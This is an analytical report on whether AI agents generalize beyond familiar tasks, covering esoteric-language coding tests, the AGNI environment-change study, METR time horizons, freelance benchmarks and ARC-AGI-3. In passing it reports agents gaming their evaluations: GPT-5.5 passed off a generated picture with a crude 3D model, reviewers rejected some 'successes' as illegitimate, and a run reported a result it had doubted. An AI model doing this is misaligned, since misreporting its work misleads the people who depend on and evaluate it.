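A weaker agent might fail because it never thinks of writing a generator, or because it cannot build one that works. To test these explanations, Sharma and colleagues gave three weaker agents a summary of Opus's strategy, which was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, and fix the generator instead of patching its output. In another version, they also gave the agents a small code library, taken mostly from Opus's work, that contained no solutions to the 80 problems.

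| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | With advice | With advice and code | Befunge-98: no help | With advice | With advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |

The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80. Advice alone made little difference, but the code brought Sonnet level with Opus in Brainfuck. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could apparently use good tools but not build them. However, the Brainfuck library included routines for decimal arithmetic and printing, so it gave the agents solutions to some of the hardest parts of many problems, though not to whole problems.

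The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. The code for that language was a small simulator for testing programs, not a generator, and the agents could already run an interpreter as often as they liked. The study does not establish why another way to test programs helped GPT-5.4 mini solve 53 more problems.

This experiment is also relevant to Roitblat's idea of anthropogenic debt, a system's dependence on human contributions. The representation that helped the weaker agents came largely from another model, Opus, which treated a Brainfuck problem as a set of named cells and decimal digits. Roitblat assigns the work of choosing such a representation to people. People still chose which parts of Opus's work to pass on, and they supplied the problems, interpreters and language descriptions.

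### Comparing the two tests

GPT-5.4 went from a best score of 11.2% to an average of 99.7% within a few months. The model stayed the same, but several other conditions changed at once.

| Condition | Original test | Test with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | None | Files, a command line and an interpreter |
| Testing | Up to five rounds of feedback | Unlimited runs and three graded submissions |
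| Feedback from graded tests | Inputs, expected outputs and errors | No inputs or expected outputs |
| Earlier work | Each problem separate | Files kept throughout the 80 problems |
| Output limit | 32,000 tokens per response | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Languages | Five | Four, without Unlambda |

The language descriptions may have differed too. Sharma and colleagues gave the agents a description that uses "You are 72." as an example of invalid Shakespeare code, but Sharma and Chopra print a sample solution that contains this line and say they checked it.

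Better conditions alone did not guarantee high scores. Kimi K2.5 took both tests, although the follow-up's configuration lists it under an earlier model's name, so the versions may differ. As an agent, it solved 4 problems in Brainfuck, 5 in Befunge-98, 25 in Whitespace and 2 in Shakespeare, compared with best scores of 0, 2, 0 and 1 in the original test. More test runs helped only agents that could use the results. Opus improved as its limit was raised from three runs per problem and eventually removed, while Haiku stayed near the bottom throughout.

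The high scores were repeatable. Sharma and colleagues ran every agent three times in each language, and the number of problems it solved never varied by more than two between runs. When they moved Opus and GPT-5.4 to a different harness for Brainfuck and Befunge-98, each solved at most two fewer problems.

GPT-5.4 could solve nearly all the problems once it had tools and could build on its earlier work. Its low score in the earlier test, even after eight attempts, therefore did not mean that it lacked the ability. A low pass@k shows what a model can do under particular conditions, and the model may do much better under more favorable ones.

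### What the rare languages show about the two accounts

Supporters of the coverage account can argue that the agents avoided the unfamiliar part of the task. The agents translated the problems into Python, which they knew extremely well, and their scores dropped sharply when they could not. Writing a program that generates code for a simple machine is also a common computer science exercise. Brainfuck is rare only compared with major languages, and some of its 2,028 GitHub projects may well be such generators. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages were new to the models.

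Supporters of the general-method account can reply that turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is itself a general method, which people often use. The scores in the different languages also support their account.

| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score in the original test | Average of the six agents | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 35.0% | 98.8% |
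| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 83.5% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 48.1% | 100% |

Brainfuck was the hardest language for the agents on average, and GPT-5.4 solved every problem in Shakespeare. If rarity were the main obstacle, the agents should have done best in Brainfuck and worst in Shakespeare. Sharma and colleagues report that generators were not the main strategy in Shakespeare, because strong agents could write the plays directly. Four languages are too few to measure a trend, but the results fit the languages' difficulty better than their familiarity.

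This evidence is limited because the agents had a full description of each language, an interpreter that showed what their programs did, and problems they already knew how to solve in Python. All of these problems are well-structured in Simon's sense. The results show that the best agents of early 2026 could express a known method in an unfamiliar language, which is easier than finding a new method.

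### When a working plan stops working

The agents in those tests knew from the start that the language was unusual. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied changes that an agent has to discover for itself. Their software, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), takes a command-line task that an agent can already do, identifies an assumption behind a successful run, and changes the environment to make that assumption false.

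In one task, the agent has to start a server in the background and register a statistical model with it. Successful runs started the server with nohup, a standard command that keeps a program running after the user logs out. AGNI added a script that blocks nohup from starting the server, but the server still starts without nohup. One run of GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, dropped nohup and passed all three tests. Another run of the same model kept trying commands with nohup and failed all three.

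AGNI uses GPT-5.5 at every stage. GPT-5.5 first attempts the original task eight times, and the task stays in the set if at least one attempt succeeds. It then lists the assumptions behind those attempts, proposes changes that would make those assumptions false, and builds the changed environment and an adapted solution. The instructions and the criteria for success stay the same. A changed task is accepted only if the adapted solution works, the original solution fails, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in eight new attempts. GPT-5.5 also reads those attempts to confirm that the successful ones dealt with the change without cheating.

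The changes can affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do or how the environment responds. In one case, log files use a different text encoding, so an ordinary search for the word "ERROR" finds nothing. In another, a setting stops Python's package installer from looking for packages. GPT-5.5 rated 72% of the changes at least 4 out of 5 for how likely they were to occur in practice.

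Singh and colleagues measure the effect with a simple difference:

adaptation gap = success rate on original tasks − success rate on changed tasks

Seven models were tested on 345 pairs of tasks from three collections, with five attempts at each task. On the largest set, 140 pairs from Endless Terminals, the average success rate fell from 84.1% to 53.4%.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap (points) | Changed as a share of original |
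|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 66% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 37% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 49% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 37% |

Success on the original tasks was only a rough guide to success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 by about 2 points on the original tasks but trailed it by 13 on the changed ones. The gap between original and changed scores also varied by task set. On the other two sets, GPT-5.5's gap was 9.1 points for the one drawn from Terminal-Bench 2 and 21.5 points for the other.

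More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on changed tasks rose from 41.5% at its low reasoning setting to 61.9% at its high setting, but Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse at its high setting than at medium.

The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5.5, from April 2026, so the results do not cover the GPT-6 models. The study's one later model, the July version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had the smallest gap on the Endless Terminals tasks but solved no more of the changed tasks than GPT-5.5 did.

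### How much of the gap is added difficulty

A changed task may be harder even for an agent that adapts perfectly, because it requires extra work. But the number of extra steps probably accounts for little of the drop in success. The stronger models used an average of 1.4 to 2.2 extra turns on the changed tasks. If GPT-5.5's 97% success rate came from ten equally risky steps, two more such steps would lower it only to about 96%, far above the 74.5% it achieved on the changed tasks. However, the extra turns may have been much harder than the rest.

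To separate the problem of discovering the change from the problem of dealing with it, Singh and colleagues also ran the changed tasks with instructions that described the change but not how to respond. They calculate

share recovered = (success when told − success when not told) / adaptation gap

Telling the models about the change recovered an average of 71.7% of the gap on the Endless Terminals tasks, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across models. The average gap was 30.7 points, so roughly 22 points were due to missing information about the change, and roughly 9 remained after the models were told.

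The 9 points are a rough estimate of how much harder the task became to carry out, although they may also include failures to make good use of the information. The other 22 points partly reflect the difficulty anyone would have in finding the cause of an unexpected fault, so they can't all be counted as failures to adapt. The description reveals both that something changed and what caused the fault. Giving agents only a warning that something had changed would help to separate noticing the change from diagnosing it. The study also has no results from human programmers, which would show how large a gap to expect from a competent person.

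Task selection also affects the size of the gap. AGNI discards changes that leave the original solution working, which makes the gap larger than it would be for random changes. It also discards changes that GPT-5.5 never overcomes, which makes the gap smaller and may favour GPT-5.5 over other models. Singh and colleagues then chose the final pairs partly by how much the change had hurt weaker models' performance, to include a range of effects. The 30.7-point gap is therefore not an estimate of the average drop in performance that a software change would cause in ordinary use.

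Many of the faults, such as wrong text encodings, Windows line endings and overridden settings, are everyday problems that programmers discuss at length online. The large gain from disclosure suggests that the models often had the knowledge to handle such a fault but did not use it when the fault appeared without warning. This is a problem for both accounts, because neither relevant training data nor a method that worked in other runs ensured success.

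### From noticing a change to revising the plan

Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label each step of the runs on changed tasks, distinguishing between seeing evidence of the change, recognizing it as unexpected, diagnosing the cause and successfully revising the plan. An agent that receives an error message has seen evidence, but it counts as recognizing the change only if its text or actions show that it takes the message as a sign that something is wrong.

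| Model | Runs that recognized the change | Runs that diagnosed it | Runs that revised the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.6% | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| Grok-4.20 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognized the change about equally often, but Grok-4.20 was much worse at working out the cause and finding a workaround. It repeated a failed approach at least once in 40.7% of its runs, compared with 9.8% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 nearly always revised its plan successfully after recognizing the change, so most of its remaining failures seem to have occurred before that point.

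Some changes are easy to miss because they produce no error message. In one run of the task with the altered log files, GPT-5.5 identified a count of zero as suspicious, but repeated the same kind of search and reported zero anyway. Another task was to build a login service in an environment where a hidden setting stopped the finished program from starting. In one run, GPT-5.5 launched the program, found the setting and fixed the problem. In another, it confirmed only that the program file existed.

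Revised plans also led to a finished task more often when the agent had first diagnosed the cause of the problem. GPT-OSS-120B completed the task 64% of the time when it revised its plan after a diagnosis, compared with 22% when it revised without one. Diagnosis may not have caused the difference, since some faults may be easier both to diagnose and to fix. The labels also come from a model that had access to the change and the run's outcome, which could have influenced its labelling.

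### Training on changed environments

Singh and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to see whether it could learn to adapt. They compared ordinary reward training using GRPO on 8,000 unchanged tasks with training in which half the tasks had changed environments. They also tried ECHO, which trains the model both to complete the task and to predict what the terminal will display.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Changed as a share of original |
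|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| GRPO, unchanged tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| ECHO, unchanged tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 38% |
| GRPO, half changed, all different tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| GRPO, half changed, each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| Same as above, with a stated purpose for each command | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Ordinary GRPO training widened the adaptation gap, the difference between the model's success rates on original and changed tasks, from 29.2 to 45.8 points. Both rates rose in about the same proportion, so the model still solved about one changed task for every five original ones. Training on changed environments more than doubled its success on new changed tasks while reducing its success on the original ones little or not at all.

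ECHO did almost as well on the changed tasks, even though its training included no changed environments. Part of this came from better performance on tasks overall, but the share of that performance it kept under changed conditions also nearly doubled. Predicting the terminal's output may have taught the model what normally follows a command, which would make an abnormal response easier to detect. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

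In the last version, the model had to label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Singh and colleagues then added rewards for behaviour that looked like good adaptation. With one of these rewards, the model quickly followed 88.2% of failures with a step labelled as diagnosis or revision, up from 31.5%. But its success on changed tasks fell from 37.9% to 25.1%, and the share of its commands that failed rose from 17.0% to 41.2%. Two other reward schemes raised success by less than one percentage point.

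The training gains partly support both accounts. The model applied what it had learned to tasks absent from its training, as the general-method account predicts. But AGNI produced the changes for both training and testing from the same four broad groups, so the test did not require the model to handle a new kind of change. Transfer to a separate collection of tasks was also small in absolute terms, with success on its changed tasks rising from 2.7% after ordinary GRPO to 5.0% when training included both versions of each task.

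## Why a model can sell well without being reliable on unfamiliar problems

An agent that handles ordinary tasks well and altered ones badly can still be a good product, because customers mostly give it ordinary tasks. How much they will pay depends on what they ask for and how much harm a wrong answer would do them, and neither is a property of the model. High sales are therefore consistent with both the coverage account and the general-method account.

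### How common requests hide rare failures

In use, a model's average accuracy weights each kind of request by how often customers make it. Take a hypothetical model that gets 98% of familiar requests right and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 5% of its requests are unfamiliar, its average accuracy is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%

When 30% of requests are unfamiliar, the same model averages 80.6%. A second model that got 95.1% of every kind of request right would look the same as the first in a monthly summary, but it would be more than twice as likely to solve an unfamiliar problem.

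Suppose 5% of requests are unfamiliar, and a model answers 40% of those and 98% of the familiar ones correctly. The unfamiliar requests then cause about three fifths of the errors, but the commercial reward for fixing those errors is small. Raising accuracy on unfamiliar requests to 80% would raise average accuracy by 2 percentage points, while removing every error on familiar requests would raise it by 1.9. A developer who wants a better average can therefore do almost as well by improving only on familiar requests.

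Customers also change the mix of familiar and unfamiliar jobs that a model receives. Suppose 30 of every 100 jobs at a company are unfamiliar, and the staff learn to do 26 of those themselves. The model then receives 70 familiar jobs and 4 unfamiliar ones, and its accuracy rises from 80.6% to about 95% although the model has not changed. The share of unfamiliar jobs can also rise, for instance when an update breaks an assumption that an agent relied on, as in the AGNI tests.

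### The value of an answer with and without a check

Let p be the chance that an answer is right, V the value of a right answer and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. An answer that nobody checks is worth on average

pV − (1 − p)L

If a check costs c and catches every error, the customer discards the wrong answers and the average value becomes

pV − c

If the model is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8), a right answer is worth $100 (V) and a wrong one loses $1,000 (L), then an unchecked answer is worth −$120 on average. A $10 check raises this to +$70. Without a check, the model would have to be right about 91% of the time to break even. The table applies the same prices to the hypothetical model.

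| Requests | Average accuracy | Value without a check | Value with a $10 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All familiar | 98% | $78 | $88 |
| 5% unfamiliar | 95.1% | $46 | $85 |
| 30% unfamiliar | 80.6% | −$113 | $71 |
| All unfamiliar | 40% | −$560 | $30 |

A model can thus be worth paying for even on problems it usually gets wrong, if someone can recognize the right answers cheaply. Checking is worthwhile whenever c is less than (1 − p)L. If a wrong answer costs only $20, as it might for a first draft that somebody will rewrite anyway, an 80% accurate model is worth $76 unchecked and $70 checked, so the customer should skip the check.

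A customer without the model would usually do the work by hand, at a cost h. If checking an answer costs c and the model is right with probability p, someone who checks each answer and redoes the wrong ones by hand spends c + (1 − p)h on average. This is less than h when c is less than ph. For a model that is right 40% of the time, checking must cost less than 40% of doing the job, before counting the price of the model. Software with a good set of tests easily meets this condition, as does a formal proof with a proof checker. A legal opinion often does not, because a careful reviewer has to repeat much of the research. A business strategy may take years to prove right or wrong.

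Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches a share q of the errors, the value is pV − (1 − p)(1 − q)L − c. In the $1,000 example, the value is $50 if the check catches 90% of errors and negative if it catches less than 65%.

The customer usually bears the full cost of reviewing a model's answers and of any mistake that gets through. A provider that charges by the token earns the same for a wrong answer as for a right one of equal length. Google is both seller and customer, since its engineers use its own models. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers review it afterwards.

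### How errors build up over many steps

A small error rate per step can produce a high failure rate over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is sⁿ. An agent that gets 98% of steps right would complete a 20-step task about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). To complete it 90% of the time, the agent would need to get about 99.5% of steps right (0.9^(1/20)), which means making roughly a quarter as many errors.

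This calculation is too pessimistic when an agent can repair its mistakes. If it notices and corrects a share r of its failed steps, each step effectively succeeds with probability s + (1 − s)r. With s = 0.98 and r = 0.75, this is 0.995, so the agent completes 20 steps 90% of the time even though it makes as many mistakes as before. An agent can recover only if it can detect the mistake and still undo it. It can do both when a program crashes during testing, but often can do neither after sending a payment to the wrong account.

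The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. An agent that misreads its instructions at the start may get nearly every later step wrong. Errors then cluster in some runs, so more runs are error-free than sⁿ predicts. Success on such tasks depends less on their length than on whether the agent understood them.

A coding agent can recover from an error and still produce a wrong result. When the software company GitLab (2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 Argon as a coding agent, it completed 93.8% of the runs that hit a tool error or a timeout. Over the whole trial, the agent finished 93.3% of the tasks but solved only 73.3%, where solving a task meant that its changes passed all the tests. If the two figures describe the same runs, at least one task in five was finished but wrong. GitLab published these results to promote its own product, so the gap between finished and solved tasks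 is more convincing than the high completion rates.

### How long a task models can complete

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures how an agent's success depends on the length of a task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the agent takes, since agents usually finish them several times faster than people.

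METR's estimates depend heavily on the success rate chosen. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's estimates for the best public models of February and March 2026 as about 12 hours at 50% success (uncertainty range 5 to 61 hours) and about 1.5 hours at 80% (50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). METR judged that the companies' best internal models probably reached 16 hours or more at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%.

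Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve itself gives a rough idea of what the answer might be. It can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

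where t is the human time, H the 50% horizon and b the steepness. Horizons of 12 hours and 1.5 hours imply that b is 2/3. The same curve then gives 27 minutes at 90% success and 44 seconds at 99%.

The last figure is extrapolated far outside the range where the curve is well tested, and a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 models gives a specific reason to distrust it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) did not assume that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that it hardly rose for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

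Success falls more gradually with task length than it would if every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, with more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones. Under a constant risk, the 50% horizon would be ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times the 80% horizon. Metavert puts the actual ratio at between four and ten across a group of recent models. The ratio is probably higher because tasks of equal length differ greatly in how well they suit a model.

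METR found a similar pattern when it ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, never succeeded on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, it would have succeeded in six out of six attempts on fewer than 2% of tasks. So, as with GPT-5.4 on *SWE Atlas*, much of its success came from tasks it solved every time. This helps explain how an agent with a mediocre average can be useful, since a customer who learns which tasks it reliably solves can get consistent results on those. But the customer has to learn this by trying, and what they learn may not apply to a new kind of task.

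The trend is more certain than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successful ones made the horizons 28–47% longer. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit on its ability. METR now warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

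METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If both double every four months and the 50% horizon is eight times as long as the 80% horizon, then in about a year models will succeed 80% of the time on tasks of the length they now complete half the time. On this evidence, reliability on well-specified software tasks is improving, but the 80% horizon is still much shorter than the 50% horizon that people usually quote.

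That conclusion depends on how METR scores the tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, no task involves working with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes, so agents have more room to recover than they would in many jobs. Automatic scoring can also be wrong. According to Metavert, METR reviewers checked runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and rejected at least 16% of them as illegitimate.

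In November 2026, METR published results from a larger set of tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker at work that requires judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks differ from coding both in how familiar they are and in how hard answers are to check during training, so the results do not show which difference held the models back.

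### Work inside the AI laboratories

Data from the laboratories' own staff show agents handling much shorter tasks than METR's tests do. Using figures that Google and OpenAI published in autumn 2026, Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. On METR's tasks, the figure was about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, and projections for newer models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

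Much of this gap comes from how people measure time. METR's contractors start with no knowledge of the project, and an expert who knows it might finish as much as ten times faster. A tenfold correction would reduce Naam's ratios to about three and four. The remaining gap may reflect the messiness of real work, but it could also come from different standards for success or a poor projection.

OpenAI also reports rapid improvement. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* summarizes OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). From March to October, the share of two- to four-hour research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs and 25% of the time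 when writing the software that serves models to users.

A success rate of 46% can still save time. By the rule given earlier, handing over a three-hour task is worthwhile if a researcher can check the result in less than 0.46 × 180 = 83 minutes, ignoring the cost of the agent. At a 25% success rate, the limit is 45 minutes. TechRadar adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that are hard to correct, so for some tasks checking may well take longer than the limit.

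Google's findings are consistent with this division of labour. Its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, and that people remain involved even where AI has automated parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's figure that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The model did not necessarily fail in those cases, because an engineer may step in to choose between two acceptable designs or explain what the change is for, as well as to correct a mistake. Still, only about one change in eight went through without such help, at a company where AI writes most of the code.

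Agents can speed up research considerably without working alone. According to Naam, METR estimates that Anthropic's internal measure of AI capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judges that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano instead attribute much of the acceleration to increased spending.

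### Freelance projects and the cost of a success

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests agents on a much wider range of work, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. People compare each agent's work with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good.

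When the test first appeared, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) The later agents also had better supporting software, including a second agent that criticized each draft, so the increase is not due to the models alone. These results do not include the GPT-6 models.

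A low success rate can make an agent cost more than its work is worth. The average project in the test paid $633, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 for each one. If it spent the whole budget every time, its 15.8% success rate would yield accepted work worth an average of 0.158 × $633 = $100 per project, $50 less than the agent cost to run. Someone would also have to examine about six deliverables to find one good enough to use. Actual costs may have been lower, because the center set the budget so that agents would seldom reach it.

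The client also cannot rely on another model to check the work. The center built an automated judge, adjusted it until it agreed with people about earlier models, and then tried it on two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people rejected at least 65% of the projects that the judge accepted. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture of a bathroom that an image generator had made. Discovering this required opening the 3D model in the right program, and agents are still poor at using such programs.

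Models' success rate on the index does not fall as projects take people longer, so the index has no meaningful time horizon. Current models fail at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish some coding jobs in minutes that would take a person hours. This is further evidence that the kind of work can matter more than the number of steps. However, the center did not measure how closely each project resembled the models' training data, so the low scores could come from unfamiliar work or from weak skills with sound and 3D software. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so an agent that completed all of them could still be unable to take over a whole profession.

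Agents are more competitive on small pieces of work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared what people and agents spend to achieve the same improvement. METR used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six models up to $10,000 each per run. Agents gave better value than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, and the best gains were about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The estimate for people is very uncertain, but the pattern suggests that models sell well partly because customers can buy the cheap early gains from an agent and leave the harder ones to people.

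### What revenue can and cannot show

Demand for language models is very large. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. That was roughly the same as two months earlier, although OpenAI describes itself as growing rapidly. TechRadar reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, and that the top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. This is weaker evidence of value than outside sales, because the researchers were not spending their own money.

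Customers who keep paying presumably get something useful, which is evidence against the view that these systems hardly work at all. But revenue depends on the number of requests, the price and what customers expect, and it doesn't show which answers were right. A model that fails on 60% of unfamiliar requests could earn as much as one that fails on 5% of all requests. Revenue also leaves out what customers spend on checking and correcting the answers.

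Revenue also does not show that customers cover the cost of the service. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, so OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Some of that spending goes to developing future models, so the loss does not prove that each answer sells below cost. Revenue was flat in the autumn. Customers might have reached the limit of what the models do reliably, but cheaper rivals or lower prices could also explain it.

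### Driverless cars as a comparison

Driverless cars, though not language models, show that a system can perform very well on average and still fail in unusual conditions. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on November 11, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around the highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026.

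Waymo says the incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not have appeared in the injury statistics, however often they happened. The safety record is also an average over the roads and conditions in which Waymo chose to operate. It is strong evidence about ordinary driving there, but it is little help in predicting how a car will respond to a road layout it has rarely encountered.

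A passenger in a driverless car cannot check each decision before the car acts on it, so Waymo bears much more of the consequences of errors than a company that sells draft text or code. By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). It responded to the freeway problem by changing which trips it accepted. On November 18, its cars were still running on city streets, giving more than half a million rides a week.

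## Tests built from new puzzles and games

Waymo's safety record is an average over mostly ordinary driving, whereas a test can consist entirely of unfamiliar tasks. Chollet's ARC-AGI series is the best-known attempt to build such a test. Its tasks require only basic ideas about objects, number and space, and the official ones are private, so a model should gain nothing by recalling its training data.

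### From grid puzzles to games

A task in ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet introduced in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each task has its own rule, so the answer to one does not give the answer to another.

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that had trained on the public tasks, scored 75.7% on private tasks, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format, but its rules involve several steps, so people need about five minutes per task instead of 30 seconds. The winner of that year's contest scored 24% with a small model trained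 on generated puzzles and then again during the test. Larger reasoning models mostly solved ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It leaves out what the objects are, how they behave and what counts as winning. In the game tu93, for instance, the player has to discover that the grid is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

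The designers left letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic moves, while later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers also ran programs that moved at random, and aimed to reject any level such a program could beat more than once in 10,000 tries.

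Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, and keeps the last 55 for its contest. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the private games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

### How people set the standard

The foundation tested people in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, without instructions, and staff stopped them after 30 minutes at most. 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. A game could enter the test only if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished every level.

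ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI, but these figures measure different things. The 100% means that some people finished each game, not that a typical person finished them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and people finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that, on the scale ARC Prize uses for models, the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games.

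That scale is based on the number of actions. Every command that the player sends to the game counts as one action, while reasoning and the use of other tools count as none. If people need h actions for a level and the model needs a, then

level score = (h / a)²

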